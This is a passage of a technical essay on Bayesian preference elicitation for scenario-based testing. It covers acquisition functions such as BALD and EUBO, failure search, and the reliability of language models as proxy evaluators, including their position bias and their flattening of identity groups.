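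Repeated questions can expose the error, but only if residents see the full plans. The part of the utility that service can't explain has a standard deviation of 0.9, and the model treats it as noise. If the resident's real noise is λ = 0.5, the fitted noise is √(0.25 + 0.81) ≈ 1.03. With normally distributed plans, the model predicts that the resident will give the same answer twice to a randomly chosen question only 51% of the time. The resident would do so 78% of the time, because the farmland in each plan stays the same when the question is repeated. A judge who is much more consistent than the fitted noise implies is probably responding to something missing from the model's inputs.

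This check can't work if residents see only the listed metrics. They learn nothing about farmland, so their answers fit the model perfectly. SEED-SET's questions are of this kind. The evaluator receives a description of the task, the metrics of two scenarios and the criterion for choosing between them. The people running the evaluation would need to show residents some complete plans, or ask them what else they would want to know.

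Listing every conceivable metric also makes preferences harder to learn. With a length scale of 0.5, going from four metrics to ten reduces the typical correlation between two outcomes from 0.26 to 0.04, so the model learns less about other plans from each answer. It can recover most of this loss by giving irrelevant metrics long length scales, but it needs extra answers to identify them. Including too many metrics is still a smaller mistake than leaving one out, because no number of answers will make up for a missing metric. Interviews before the list is final would help, though some people in the kidney interviews decided whether a feature mattered only while they were talking about it.

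## Choosing the next scenario and the next question

A resident who answers 50 questions about a shortlist of 50 grid plans judges only about 4% of the 1,225 possible pairs, so a lot depends on which pairs evaluators pick. An *acquisition function* scores every candidate question or scenario, and the procedure picks the candidate with the highest score. Evaluators who want to learn a resident's utility across all plans need a different function from those who only want to find the best or worst plan.

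### How much an answer reveals

Asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict often wastes questions. An answer can be unpredictable because the resident values the two plans about equally and answers almost at random, and asking then doesn't help. Asking helps only when the answer is unpredictable because the model's estimate of what the resident values is uncertain.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two cases using entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. If one of two answers has probability p, the entropy is

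H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero when the answer is certain. Since the aim is to become less uncertain about the utility function h, a natural score for a question is

gain = entropy of h now − expected entropy of h after the answer

This form is hard to calculate. Evaluators would have to refit the model for both possible answers to every question, which means 2,450 fits for 1,225 pairs. The entropy of a function with infinitely many values is also not well defined.

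The gain is also the mutual information between h and the answer, and mutual information is symmetric. It equals the entropy of h plus the entropy of the answer, minus the entropy of the two together, so h and the answer can swap places:

gain = H(predicted answer) − average over h of H(answer if h were known)

Both terms now describe a single binary answer, and one fit of the model is enough to score every question. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The gain is high when the utility functions that fit the data each predict an answer confidently but disagree about which one.

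If the posterior is approximately normal, the gain has a closed form. Divide the utility difference between the two outcomes by √2 λ, and let m and s² be the mean and variance of the result. Then

gain ≈ H( Φ( m / √(s² + 1) ) ) − C exp( −m² / (2(s² + C²)) ) / √(s² + C²)

where C² = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.089, so C ≈ 1.043.

For the resident with λ = 0.5, √2 λ = 0.707. Suppose the model gives each answer a probability of exactly 50% on two questions. The first compares two plans unlike anything the resident has judged, and their utility difference has variance 1. Rescaling doubles this to 2, and the gain is 1 − 1.043/√3.089 ≈ 0.41 bits. The second compares two plans that earlier answers have shown to be about equally good, so the variance is only 0.05. Rescaling doubles this to 0.1, and the gain is 1 − 1.043/√1.189 ≈ 0.04 bits.

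The first question is about nine times as informative as the second, although both answers are equally hard to predict. Even a question with a fairly predictable answer can be more informative than the second. If the expected gap is 1.22 and its variance is 1, the model predicts the choice with 84% confidence, but the information gain is still 0.27 bits.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point using variances. The variance of a two-way answer predicted at 50% is always 0.25, however many answers evaluators have collected about similar pairs. The paper therefore uses the variance of the choice probability, which shrinks as evaluators collect more answers. This variance is 0.116 and 0.014 for the two example questions.

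The subtracted term in the gain measures how uncertain the resident's answer would be even if their utility were known exactly. The rule therefore favours questions that the resident finds easy but the model can't yet predict. This is useful with real people, because they take longer over close decisions and answer them less consistently.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, apply active questioning to robots. In their user study, people watched a robot arm play two shots in a variant of mini-golf and said which they preferred. The researchers stress that each comparison yields at most 1 bit. If all 1,048,576 placements on the grid were equally likely to be a resident's favourite, finding it would take at least 20 perfect answers, or about 49 answers at 0.41 bits each. The kernel reduces the number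 needed because similar plans have similar utilities.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on three preference datasets derived from measured quantities, and it learned clearly faster than choosing questions at random. It sometimes did badly on the first few questions. They think this may be because they had fixed the kernel settings in advance, and they suggest choosing the first few questions at random and then fitting the settings.

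The approximation to the posterior matters more for choosing the next question than for ranking outcomes. On a medical classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues found that expectation propagation lost about 8% of the best available information gain by selecting the wrong data point, while the Laplace approximation lost about 42%. An evaluator who uses Laplace because it is fast may therefore need more answers from each resident.

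BALD also looks only one question ahead. Planning the whole sequence is computationally intractable, but Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that this greedy approach can come close to the best plan.

### Looking for the best outcome

BALD is as likely to ask about terrible plans as about excellent ones. This is right for someone who wants an accurate utility everywhere, but someone who wants to recommend a plan doesn't need to know which of two terrible plans is worse. For this purpose, Lin and colleagues introduced the *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

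EUBO(y, y′) = average over h of max( h(y), h(y′) )

If the two utilities have expected values μ and μ′, and their difference has variance v, a normal posterior gives

EUBO = μ Φ(d/√v) + μ′ Φ(−d/√v) + √v φ(d/√v)

with d = μ − μ′. The score rises when either plan looks good and when their difference is uncertain.

The table compares EUBO with the information gain for the same resident.

| Question | Expected utilities | Variance of the difference | Predicted choice of the first plan | Information gain | EUBO |
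|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfamiliar plans that look poor | −1 and −1 | 1 | 50% | 0.41 bits | −0.60 |
| Two familiar plans that look good | 1 and 1 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.04 bits | 1.09 |
| A good plan and an uncertain rival | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 66% | 0.38 bits | 1.20 |

BALD would ask about the two poor plans, and EUBO would test the good plan against its rival.

Lin and colleagues derive EUBO from a decision problem in which evaluators can ask one more question and must then recommend a plan. If the judge makes no errors, the question with the highest EUBO gives the highest expected utility for the recommended plan. If the judge is noisy, the value of that question is at most 0.43λ below the best value possible with a perfect judge.

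For the resident with λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.21, but the real loss can be much smaller. Suppose there are only two plans, both with an expected utility of 0, and the difference between their utilities has variance 1. A perfect judge's answer would raise the expected utility of the recommendation by 0.40, and this resident's answer would raise it by 0.33, so the loss is about 0.07.

In Lin and colleagues' simulations, EUBO did at least as well as BALD and random questions on all four main problems when its questions were restricted to outcomes that the first GP predicted were achievable. BALD with the same restriction was a close second. When EUBO's questions could cover any combination of metrics within a broad range, too many of them were about outcomes that no design could produce. In the grid example, this would mean asking residents about a plan that costs almost nothing and serves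 every rural home.

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to questions with more than two options and explains why it works better than *expected improvement*, a popular rule for optimising measured quantities. Expected improvement selects options likely to beat the current favourite. It stops selecting the favourite itself once its value is well known, because measuring it again can't produce an improvement. This makes sense for measurements, but in comparisons the favourite is the standard for judging new plans. Without it, evaluators learn how the new plans compare with each other but not whether any of them is better than the favourite.

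Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which expected improvement never finds the best option, however many questions are asked. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected shortfall under EUBO goes to zero. In their main tests, they used each method to choose 150 pairwise questions after a random start, and EUBO did best on five of six problems. One of those five was based on 100 comparisons in which real people judged which computer animation looked more like fire, but a model fitted to those comparisons generated the answers used in the test.

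Offering four options at a time reduced the number of questions needed, and going from four to six helped less. The saving in effort is smaller than the drop in questions, because choosing the best of four plans amounts to three comparisons and takes more reading. Computing each EUBO question took 7 to 12 seconds on average. Astudillo and colleagues suggest preparing the next question for every possible answer while the person is still thinking.

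González and colleagues instead use a model that directly predicts the winner of each pair, or duel. They rate an option by its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and define three acquisition functions. Pure exploration selects the duel whose win probability is most uncertain. Copeland expected improvement selects the duel most likely to raise the best rating. Duelling Thompson sampling draws one plausible function from the posterior, takes the option rated highest under that function, and pairs it with the opponent against which its chance of winning is most uncertain.

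On four test functions with one or two inputs, duelling Thompson sampling was consistently the best after 200 duels. Copeland expected improvement concentrated too much on the options that looked best early on, and was so slow that González and colleagues ran it on only one function. An average win rate exists even when preferences form a cycle, but the model takes a pair of options as input, which doubles the number of input dimensions.

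A recent application matches people with language models. In Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, a user compares responses from pairs of models, and a GP with the probit likelihood estimates how much they value each model. The next models to compare are those with the highest *upper confidence bound*,

score = mean + β × standard deviation

averaged over several possible sets of priorities that the user might have. A larger β puts more weight on models the user hasn't tried. The method also keeps to a limit on money and on rounds of questioning, which would be useful to anyone whose simulator or stakeholders are expensive.

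### SEED-SET's rule, term by term

The rules for choosing questions assume that someone has already measured the outcomes or can invent plausible ones. SEED-SET has to choose scenarios before simulating them, so its acquisition function also has to account for uncertainty about the metrics. Parashar and colleagues score a pair of candidate scenarios x by

V(x) = I(g; y) + average over y of [ I(h; z) + mean of h(y) ]

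where I is mutual information, z is the evaluator's answer, and the average runs over the metrics that g predicts for x.

The term I(g; y) measures how much the simulation would reveal about the system. For one metric with normal noise of variance σ², it equals ½ log₂(1 + variance/σ²). In the example of resilience and generation at one junction, σ² was 0.1 and the variance was 0.09 at 2 MW, 0.40 at 1 MW and 1.00 at 5 MW, so a new simulation would give 0.46, 1.16 and 1.73 bits respectively. Choosing by this term alone would put the next simulation at 5 MW, far from anything already tested.

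The term I(h; z) is the information gain of Houlsby and colleagues, applied to the metrics instead of the scenario. It is high when the simulation is likely to produce two outcomes whose comparison would reveal a lot about the stakeholder's preferences. The last term is the expected utility, which directs the search towards outcomes that the stakeholder probably prefers.

The formula weights the three terms equally, although they are on different scales. A simulation can yield several bits, because the information from independent metrics adds up, while a two-way answer yields at most one bit. The simulator term therefore probably dominates early on, when little is known about the system.

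The utility term has no natural scale. Suppose scenario A offers 1.5 bits of information and an expected utility of 0.4, and scenario B offers 0.7 bits and an expected utility of 1.0. A scores higher, at 1.9 to B's 1.7. Doubling all the utilities and the judge's noise leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but B then scores higher, at 2.7 to A's 2.3. The balance between exploring and pursuing good outcomes therefore depends partly on an arbitrary modelling choice. Adding explicit weights to the formula would at least make that choice visible.

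Parashar and colleagues tested the terms on the fire-rescue task by running one version of the rule with only the information terms and another with only expected utility. The full rule found the highest-scoring scenarios, followed by the expected-utility version and then the information-only version. Parashar and colleagues describe the full rule's improvement over expected utility alone as incremental, and attribute the information-only version's poor result to inefficient exploration of a high-dimensional space.

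This ranking is expected, because the scoring formula rewards preferred outcomes and the information-only version doesn't select for them. A fairer test of the information terms would measure how well each version predicts the evaluator's answers to new, randomly chosen comparisons. The experiment also removes both information terms together, so it can't show whether learning about the drone or learning about the evaluator mattered more. The full rule also had the highest coverage of the three, which is surprising because the information-only version only explores.

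Parashar and colleagues also compared their rule with four variants of Lin and colleagues' preference exploration on the 5-bus grid:

| Variant | How it chooses scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I | EUBO first, then expected improvement | Started well but lost ground in the second half |
| II | Expected improvement first, then EUBO | Improved later but stayed below SEED-SET |
| III | EUBO throughout, with a new sample from the metrics model at each step | Better than I and II, below SEED-SET |
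| IV | Expected improvement throughout, with EUBO for the preference questions | Followed a similar path to SEED-SET but settled at a lower score |

The results for Variants I and II suggest that a fixed switch between two rules is risky, because the outcome depends on when the switch happens. Variant IV is the closest competitor, and like SEED-SET it refits both models after every step. The comparison covers only the smaller grid, where even a single GP came fairly close to SEED-SET. Parashar and colleagues chose the four variants from a framework they describe as open-ended, so another variant might do better.

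As the rules that favour good outcomes narrow the search, both scenarios in a pair tend to be good and their utilities get closer. A real stakeholder would then face a growing number of close decisions, which people make least consistently. A language model that applies a fixed written criterion may not have this difficulty, so the ablations don't show how serious it would be for people.

### Searching for failures

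Expected utility steers the search towards outcomes that the evaluator rates highly. If "preferred" means "better for the residents", SEED-SET finds excellent grid plans, and little directs it towards harmful ones. To find failures, someone has to define "preferred" as "worse for the residents".

The fire-rescue prompt does this by telling the evaluator to prefer scenarios with more damage. But its specific criterion leaves out damage from fires the drone doesn't treat, so it doesn't directly steer the search toward cases where the drone fails to act.

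To search for the worst scenarios, evaluators can still ask stakeholders the more natural question of which of two outcomes is better, and then put a minus sign in front of expected utility in the acquisition function. This works because the probit formula is symmetric and the prior mean is zero, so reversing every answer only changes the sign of the fitted utility. Evaluators can therefore use the same answers to look for both the best and the worst scenarios.

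Searching by expected utility can miss rare failures even with the minus sign. Suppose scenario A is the earlier plan, with a 16% chance of a voltage violation and an expected utility of −0.32, and scenario B has a certain utility of −0.5. The search would choose B, although only A can break the voltage limit. Reversing Nguyen and colleagues' confidence bound would help. With β = 1, the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.05 for A and −0.5 for B, so the search would simulate A first. SEED-SET's information terms may also favour A, but they reward uncertainty about good and bad outcomes equally.

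Because such a search looks for bad cases, finding 30 bad outcomes in 50 scenarios doesn't mean that the system fails 60% of the time. Estimating a failure rate takes a separate random sample from the conditions in which the system will operate. Even the outcome with the lowest utility may be acceptable, because comparisons show which outcomes stakeholders prefer but not which ones they would accept. The search produces a list of cases for people to examine.

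### When random questions do as well

All of these rules use the current model to decide what to ask, so a wrong model can lead to uninformative questions. Keswani and colleagues examined this problem with simulated people, or agents, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, the paper that supplied SEED-SET's baselines.

Each experiment used 50 agents, who answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The options had between 3 and 15 features, each valued from 1 to 10. Most agents scored an option by a weighted sum of its features, with random weights between −1 and 1. At every step, the active methods chose one of 1,000 new comparisons. The Bayesian method used Houlsby and colleagues' information gain, and the version-space method picked the comparison closest to the boundary between its two predicted answers. A third method asked random questions.

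Keswani and colleagues then fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers from each method and tested its predictions on 1,000 other comparisons. Using the same kind of model for every method isolates the effect of the questions.

When the agents had stable, noiseless, linear preferences, both active methods beat random questions in every setting. The researchers then broke these assumptions in turn:

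| What the agent does | Bayesian active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Drops all but its most important feature after 10 comparisons (5 features) | Ahead again within 10 comparisons |
| Drops all but its most important feature after 20 or 30 comparisons (10 features) | Similar or worse for the rest of the test |
| Switches to unrelated weights (5 features) | Ahead again within 20 comparisons |
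| Switches to unrelated weights (10 features) | Similar or worse after the switch |
| Simplifies to its four most important features | Recovers well and stays ahead |
| Uses a decision tree (few features) | Similar or worse |
| Uses a decision tree (many features) | Slightly better after 30 comparisons |
| Combines features, with few combinations relative to the number of features | Better after 30 comparisons |
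| Uses features that the model can't see | Advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
| Makes random errors in its answers | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Draws slightly different weights for each question | About the same at almost every noise level |

A late change in preferences is especially harmful because active learning chooses questions based on earlier answers. After 30 answers from the old preferences, the method still selects questions about what used to be uncertain. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, although the model is still fitted to the old ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less weight, but this requires evaluators to know that a change is likely.

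The two kinds of noise have very different effects. Response noise is a random error that the agent adds after comparing the utilities, and the Bayesian method accounts for it. Even at a high noise level, the Bayesian method was doing better than random questioning after about 20 comparisons. The version-space method lost its advantage as response noise increased, probably because it picks pairs with nearly equal estimated utilities, and the answers to those are the noisiest.

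Preference noise changes the weights, as if a resident cared more about cost at one moment and more about fairness at the next. It removed the advantage of both active methods at almost every noise level tested. One likely reason is that when the weights vary, the noise grows with the difference between the options, so comparing very different options no longer helps. With fixed response noise, such comparisons are informative because the utility gap is large relative to the noise.

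These results are moderately encouraging for the grid, because its preference model has only four metrics and the Bayesian method usually recovered from changes when there were few features. But SEED-SET's grid evaluator follows a rule that can produce circular preferences, which weakens the case for active questions. A missing metric, such as farmland, would weaken it further.

The agents were all simulated, and most had linear preferences that changed once, abruptly. Real people's preferences may drift gradually, or their weights may change while they also make random errors. The experiments also measure how accurately a model predicts choices, so they don't directly show how well SEED-SET would search for extreme outcomes. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people answer both random and actively chosen comparisons.

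Until such studies exist, evaluators can spread some random questions through the session as a safeguard. For example, 15 of a resident's 60 questions could be random, and an acquisition function could choose the other 45. The answers to the random questions provide a fair test of the model's predictions, as long as evaluators don't fit the model to them. They are also useful if the model turns out to be wrong. Keswani and colleagues note that actively collected data are tied to the model that selected them and may not suit another.

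## Letting a language model answer for the stakeholder

In SEED-SET's experiments, a language model compared outcomes in place of stakeholders such as rural residents and grid engineers. Parashar and colleagues say they used this *proxy evaluator* because people tire after many comparisons, experts are expensive, and unbiased experts are hard to find in little-studied fields.

These reasons are stronger for research than for a real evaluation. The researchers needed five runs of each testing method to compare them, and a stakeholder would have had to answer questions in every run. Someone who evaluates one grid once needs far fewer answers.

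### The prompt

Each prompt describes the task, gives the metrics of two scenarios, states a criterion and tells the model how to reply.

| Part | Grid prompt | Fire-rescue prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare two ways of placing generators on a 30-bus network | Compare two cases in which a drone decides whether to spray buildings or keep exploring |
| Metrics | Four numbers per plan, with a note on whether higher or lower is better | Three numbers per scenario |
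| Criterion | Prefer higher priority coverage, or lower cost if coverage differs by no more than 0.5; ignore the other two metrics | Prefer a high spread factor and high chemical damage |
| Reply | 1 or 2, then a detailed justification | 1 or 2, with no explanation |

Neither prompt describes a stakeholder. GPT-4o gets a rule and a few numbers, and the fire prompt tells it not to make up rules. GPT-4o can't report a tie or a conflict. The grid prompt asks for the number before the justification. GPT-4o writes its reply in order, so the justification can't improve the choice, though it could if it came first.

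The GP's probit likelihood is a questionable fit for these answers because it assumes that each one has an independent random error. In the base case, the researchers set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. At that setting, repeating a question mostly reproduces the earlier answer, including any mistake in it. If the model misreads a certain kind of comparison, its mistakes will therefore look like a firm preference.

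### What the robustness tests measure

The researchers varied the temperature, the prompt and the model on the fire-rescue task. They graded each run with their *preference score*, which for this task is chemical damage plus spread factor. The figures are means and standard deviations over the last ten steps, with five random starts.

| What varied | Settings | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | GPT-4o, temperature 0, original prompt | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
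| Temperature | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 | 5.4 ± 0.58 |
| Prompt | Original, a vaguer task description, a vaguer criterion | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
| Model | GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

The largest difference is 0.17, less than a third of a standard deviation, but with five runs per setting, a real change of less than about 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The vaguer criterion was to choose the scenario that seemed more difficult, but it still named the two metrics that mattered. All three models come from OpenAI.

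These results show that the procedure still finds scenarios that satisfy a stated rule when details of the evaluator change. They don't show how often two versions of the evaluator gave the same answer, because the score measures the scenarios found, not the individual choices. They also include no human judgments, so they can't show whether the evaluator agrees with people.

A judge can be very consistent and still disagree with people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a language model marked passages in AI-generated stories for African communities. For Hausa, its markings in repeated runs matched each other with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Its markings matched those of human annotators with a score of 0.08, or 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. Marking passages is harder than choosing between two options, and the annotators' markings matched each other less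 closely than those from the model's repeated runs. But a temperature test like SEED-SET's would have given this judge a good result.

### Recovering a rule that someone wrote down

A more basic objection is that the GP can only recover what the experimenters put into the prompt. For the grid, they wrote that priority coverage comes first and cost second. The language model applied this rule to pairs of plans, and the GP learned the same rule from the model's choices. A short program could have applied the rule faster and without mistakes.

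This set-up is a reasonable test of the search procedure because a known rule lets researchers check whether the search finds the right plans. When Parashar and colleagues changed the criterion from high priority coverage to low cost, the best plan changed from an expensive one with high coverage to a cheap one with low coverage. This confirms that the procedure follows the criterion it is given, but doesn't show whether any real stakeholder would have chosen that criterion.

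Even the grading formula differs from the rule in the prompt. For the grid it is

preference score = priority − 0.5 × cost

If one plan has a priority of 3 and a cost of 4, and another has a priority of 2 and a cost of 1, the prompt favours the first because the priority gap is more than 0.5. The formula favours the second, scoring it 1.5 and the first 1.0. To check how much such differences matter, the researchers had the language model judge many pairs of sampled outcomes and converted the results into ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system for game players. On both grids, the ratings followed roughly the same trend as the formula. The formula is therefore a fair summary of the model's choices overall, but it can be wrong about particular pairs.

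Parashar and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that some preferences "cannot be captured using handcrafted preference scores". They give the example of a prompt asking for a fair compromise between four groups. Few of the people who could write such a prompt could turn it into a formula, so here a language model does something that a three-line program can't.

The reply is correct, but it changes what the experiment measures. If the prompt doesn't define a fair compromise, the model has to supply a definition, and the learned utility depends partly on that definition. The robustness tests provide little evidence about this case because their criterion amounts to adding two numbers. A formula could replace the proxy there, so its answers are easy to check. They are hardest to check when no formula is available, which is also when the proxy is most needed.

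### The travel-mode data

SEED-SET's only check against human data is the study of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The dataset records six metrics for each person, including waiting time, cost and household income. The researchers gave the language model the records of 12 randomly chosen people as examples. They showed it pairs of traveller profiles from a simulator and asked which person was more likely to prefer flying. They then compared the profiles it picked with the real data on air travel.

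| Metric | Real mean | Sampled mean | Difference, in real standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 | −0.2 |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 | +1.7 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 | +1.2 |
| General cost | 113.6 | 152.7 | +1.2 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 | +1.1 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.0 |

Parashar and colleagues list income, travel time and party size as the three metrics that match best. But measured in standard deviations, income is about as far off as the two costs. They attribute the income gap, like the waiting time gap, to the simulator, which doesn't reproduce the skewed distribution of real incomes.

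That may be right, but the comparison can't separate errors in the simulator from errors in the proxy. A third possible cause is the acquisition function, which searches for high-utility profiles. It should therefore find people who are unusually likely to fly, and they may be richer than the average air passenger. The mean income could then be above 41.7 even if the proxy and the simulator were both perfect.

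The test shows that 12 real records are enough to run the procedure on human data and produce a profile that is realistic in some respects. It doesn't show that the proxy predicts anyone's choice. A direct test would take pairs of real travellers whose records were not among the 12 examples, ask the model which one flew, and count the correct answers. Even a good score would not show that the proxy can predict judgments about fairness, because the test would cover only the choice between a plane and a train.

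### How often models and people agree

Better evidence comes from research on language models as judges of text. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful of two chatbot replies and compared its choices with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who each judged about 100 pairs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65. When neither the model nor the person called a tie, they picked the same winner 88–93% of the time.

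People don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026), pairs of human raters chose the better of two AI responses and agreed at only 0.55 on a similar scale. The tasks and coefficients differ, so this doesn't show that models agree with people better than people agree with each other. Because people disagree this much, evaluators need to know how well two stakeholders agree before they can interpret a proxy's score.

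Agreement is lower in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews results for an older GPT-4 model in Indian languages. The average kappa between the model and people was 0.49 for pairwise comparisons and 0.31 for direct scores, with very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. The higher agreement on pairwise comparisons is another reason to favour them.

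Newer models are much steadier across languages. According to *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), GPT-6.1's verdicts in 22 other languages matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for a Qwen model. That test used exam questions with correct answers, whereas questions of acceptability have none. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different models agreed fairly well on whether a response was a refusal, but that agreement was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. Judging fairness on a power grid is probably more like judging cultural sensitivity.

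Averaging several models can cancel out some of their individual errors. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave ten model judges different scoring instructions, such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small neural network to combine their scores. The network explained 58% of the variance in the target ratings, compared with 50% for a plain average and 35% for the best single judge. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a chief executive. The experiment shows that a panel of models can predict the ratings another model gives while role-playing, but it did not test whether the panel can predict the ratings of real people.

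### When the order decides

SEED-SET's tests varied three things about the evaluator but didn't swap the order of the two outcomes to see whether the answer stayed the same. This is a serious omission, because many language models favour an option because it comes first or because it comes second.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and required it to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner for 24% of pairs with the most consistent judge and 53% with the least consistent. Choosing at random would change it 50% of the time. Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, one model reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when asked again in the same order and 60.9% when the order changed.

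Position bias can also change direction between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model leaned towards the second. Evaluators therefore have to measure a model's position bias on their own task rather than look up a value and subtract it.

Comparing two short lists of numbers by a written rule is easier than comparing two summaries, so the order of the options may affect SEED-SET's evaluator less. But order matters most when the options are close, as they tend to be late in a search. Asking every question in both orders would double the number of model calls, which is inexpensive. A common remedy is to keep only the answers that stay the same when the order is reversed, but this discards the close pairs, and a GP can use the fact that they are close.

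Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, keep all the answers and estimate the bias as part of the model. In the notation used here, with b for the pull of the first position, the probit version is

P(first over second) = Φ( (h(y₁) − h(y₂) + b) / (√2 λ) )

If the two plans are equally good and b is half of √2 λ, the model picks the first one 69% of the time. Without the extra term, the GP would treat part of this bias as a difference in value whenever one kind of plan tends to come first. Cai and colleagues prove that the data can separate b from the utilities if some pair appears in both orders or if the comparisons contain certain cycles.

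### Speaking for a group

A proxy can apply a written rule, as in SEED-SET's main experiments, or it can play a role given in the prompt, such as a rural resident. Role-play avoids the objection that someone has already written the rule, but the result then depends on how accurately the model portrays the group.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, had four models from 2023 answer questions as people with each of 16 identities. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom had the identity and some of whom were imitating it. On several topics, the models' answers for some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, were closer to the imitations than to the answers of people in those groups. When asked about immigration as a person with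 impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border (Wang et al., 2024).

The researchers think this happens because online text seldom reveals its author's identity, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which reduces variety in the model's answers for a group. The researchers found little misportrayal in constrained tasks, such as rating whether a phrase is toxic. This is mildly reassuring for a forced choice between two outcomes, but people's own answers also differed little between groups on those tasks, and they may differ a lot on a grid.

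More recent models have a related problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer survey questions as people with given demographics. On American attitudes, none beat a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. On a survey of values in 63 countries, such a table predicted 39% of individual answers correctly, compared with 17–25% for the models when they had to give a single answer. The larger models were no less prone to stereotypes than the smallest one.

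The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their views. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Too little variation within groups would be enough to cause this. If the variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, the group explains 10%. Reducing the variance within groups to 0.67 raises the figure to 60% without moving the groups further apart. On the grid, a role-playing proxy would probably make rural residents look more united than they are.

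The same study found that models reproduce the overall distribution of answers in a population quite well if the prompt asks for a distribution. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites more favourable research, in which simulated respondents predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. The overview in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that proxies become more accurate when they draw on interviews with the individuals they represent. A proxy given an interview with a particular resident is therefore likely to be more accurate than one given only the fact that the resident is rural.

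### Correcting the proxy with a few human answers

Parashar and colleagues cite *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) as a precedent for their evaluator, but the proxies in that paper work differently. Each proxy represents a bidder in an auction of six items, such as headphones and tablets, and keeps asking the bidder questions. Between questions, a language model guesses the value of combinations the bidder hasn't priced.

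The auction reached 75% of the best possible total value after about ten interactions per bidder with a classical method, four with a proxy that guessed the bidder's values, and two with a proxy that also began by asking an open question in ordinary language. The same language model simulated the bidders and ran the proxies, which may have made the bidders' values easier to guess. Huang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

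One of their designs phases out the guesses. After ten rounds, the proxy returns to the classical questions and multiplies its remaining guesses by 0.95 in every round, which shrinks them to 8% of their original size after 50 more rounds. The proxy learns quickly at first and still ends up with the bidder's exact values.

A GP can do something similar without a fixed timetable. Let p(y) be the utility learned from the proxy's answers, with its position bias removed, and δ(y) the difference between the proxy and the stakeholder. Then

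h(y) = α p(y) + δ(y)

The number α converts the proxy's scale into the stakeholder's, and δ has its own zero-mean GP prior. The proxy's answers inform p, and the stakeholder's answers inform α, p and δ. Theiner and colleagues' correction to a rough score has the same form.

Suppose after 300 comparisons the proxy's answers show no preference between two kinds of plan. One sends ten percentage points more power to rural districts, and the other is $5 million cheaper. Let c be the extra value a resident places on the rural kind, with a prior variance of 1, and let the resident's noise be λ = 0.5. The resident then compares such pairs and picks the rural plan each time.

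| Answers from the resident | Estimated c | Chance of choosing the rural plan next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 86% |

Three answers from the stakeholder are enough to outweigh the proxy's answers on this trade-off, however many comparisons the proxy has made. If evaluators had pooled all 303 answers, the predicted chance would still be about 50%.

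Relying on a proxy reduces the number of human answers needed, but it introduces an error that more answers from the proxy can't remove. Cai and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a large number n of human comparisons. If N plans each have a separate score and the proxy supplies a single ranking direction, the expected excess errors are approximately

people only: (N − 1) / 2n

scores tied to the proxy: 1 / 2n + Δ

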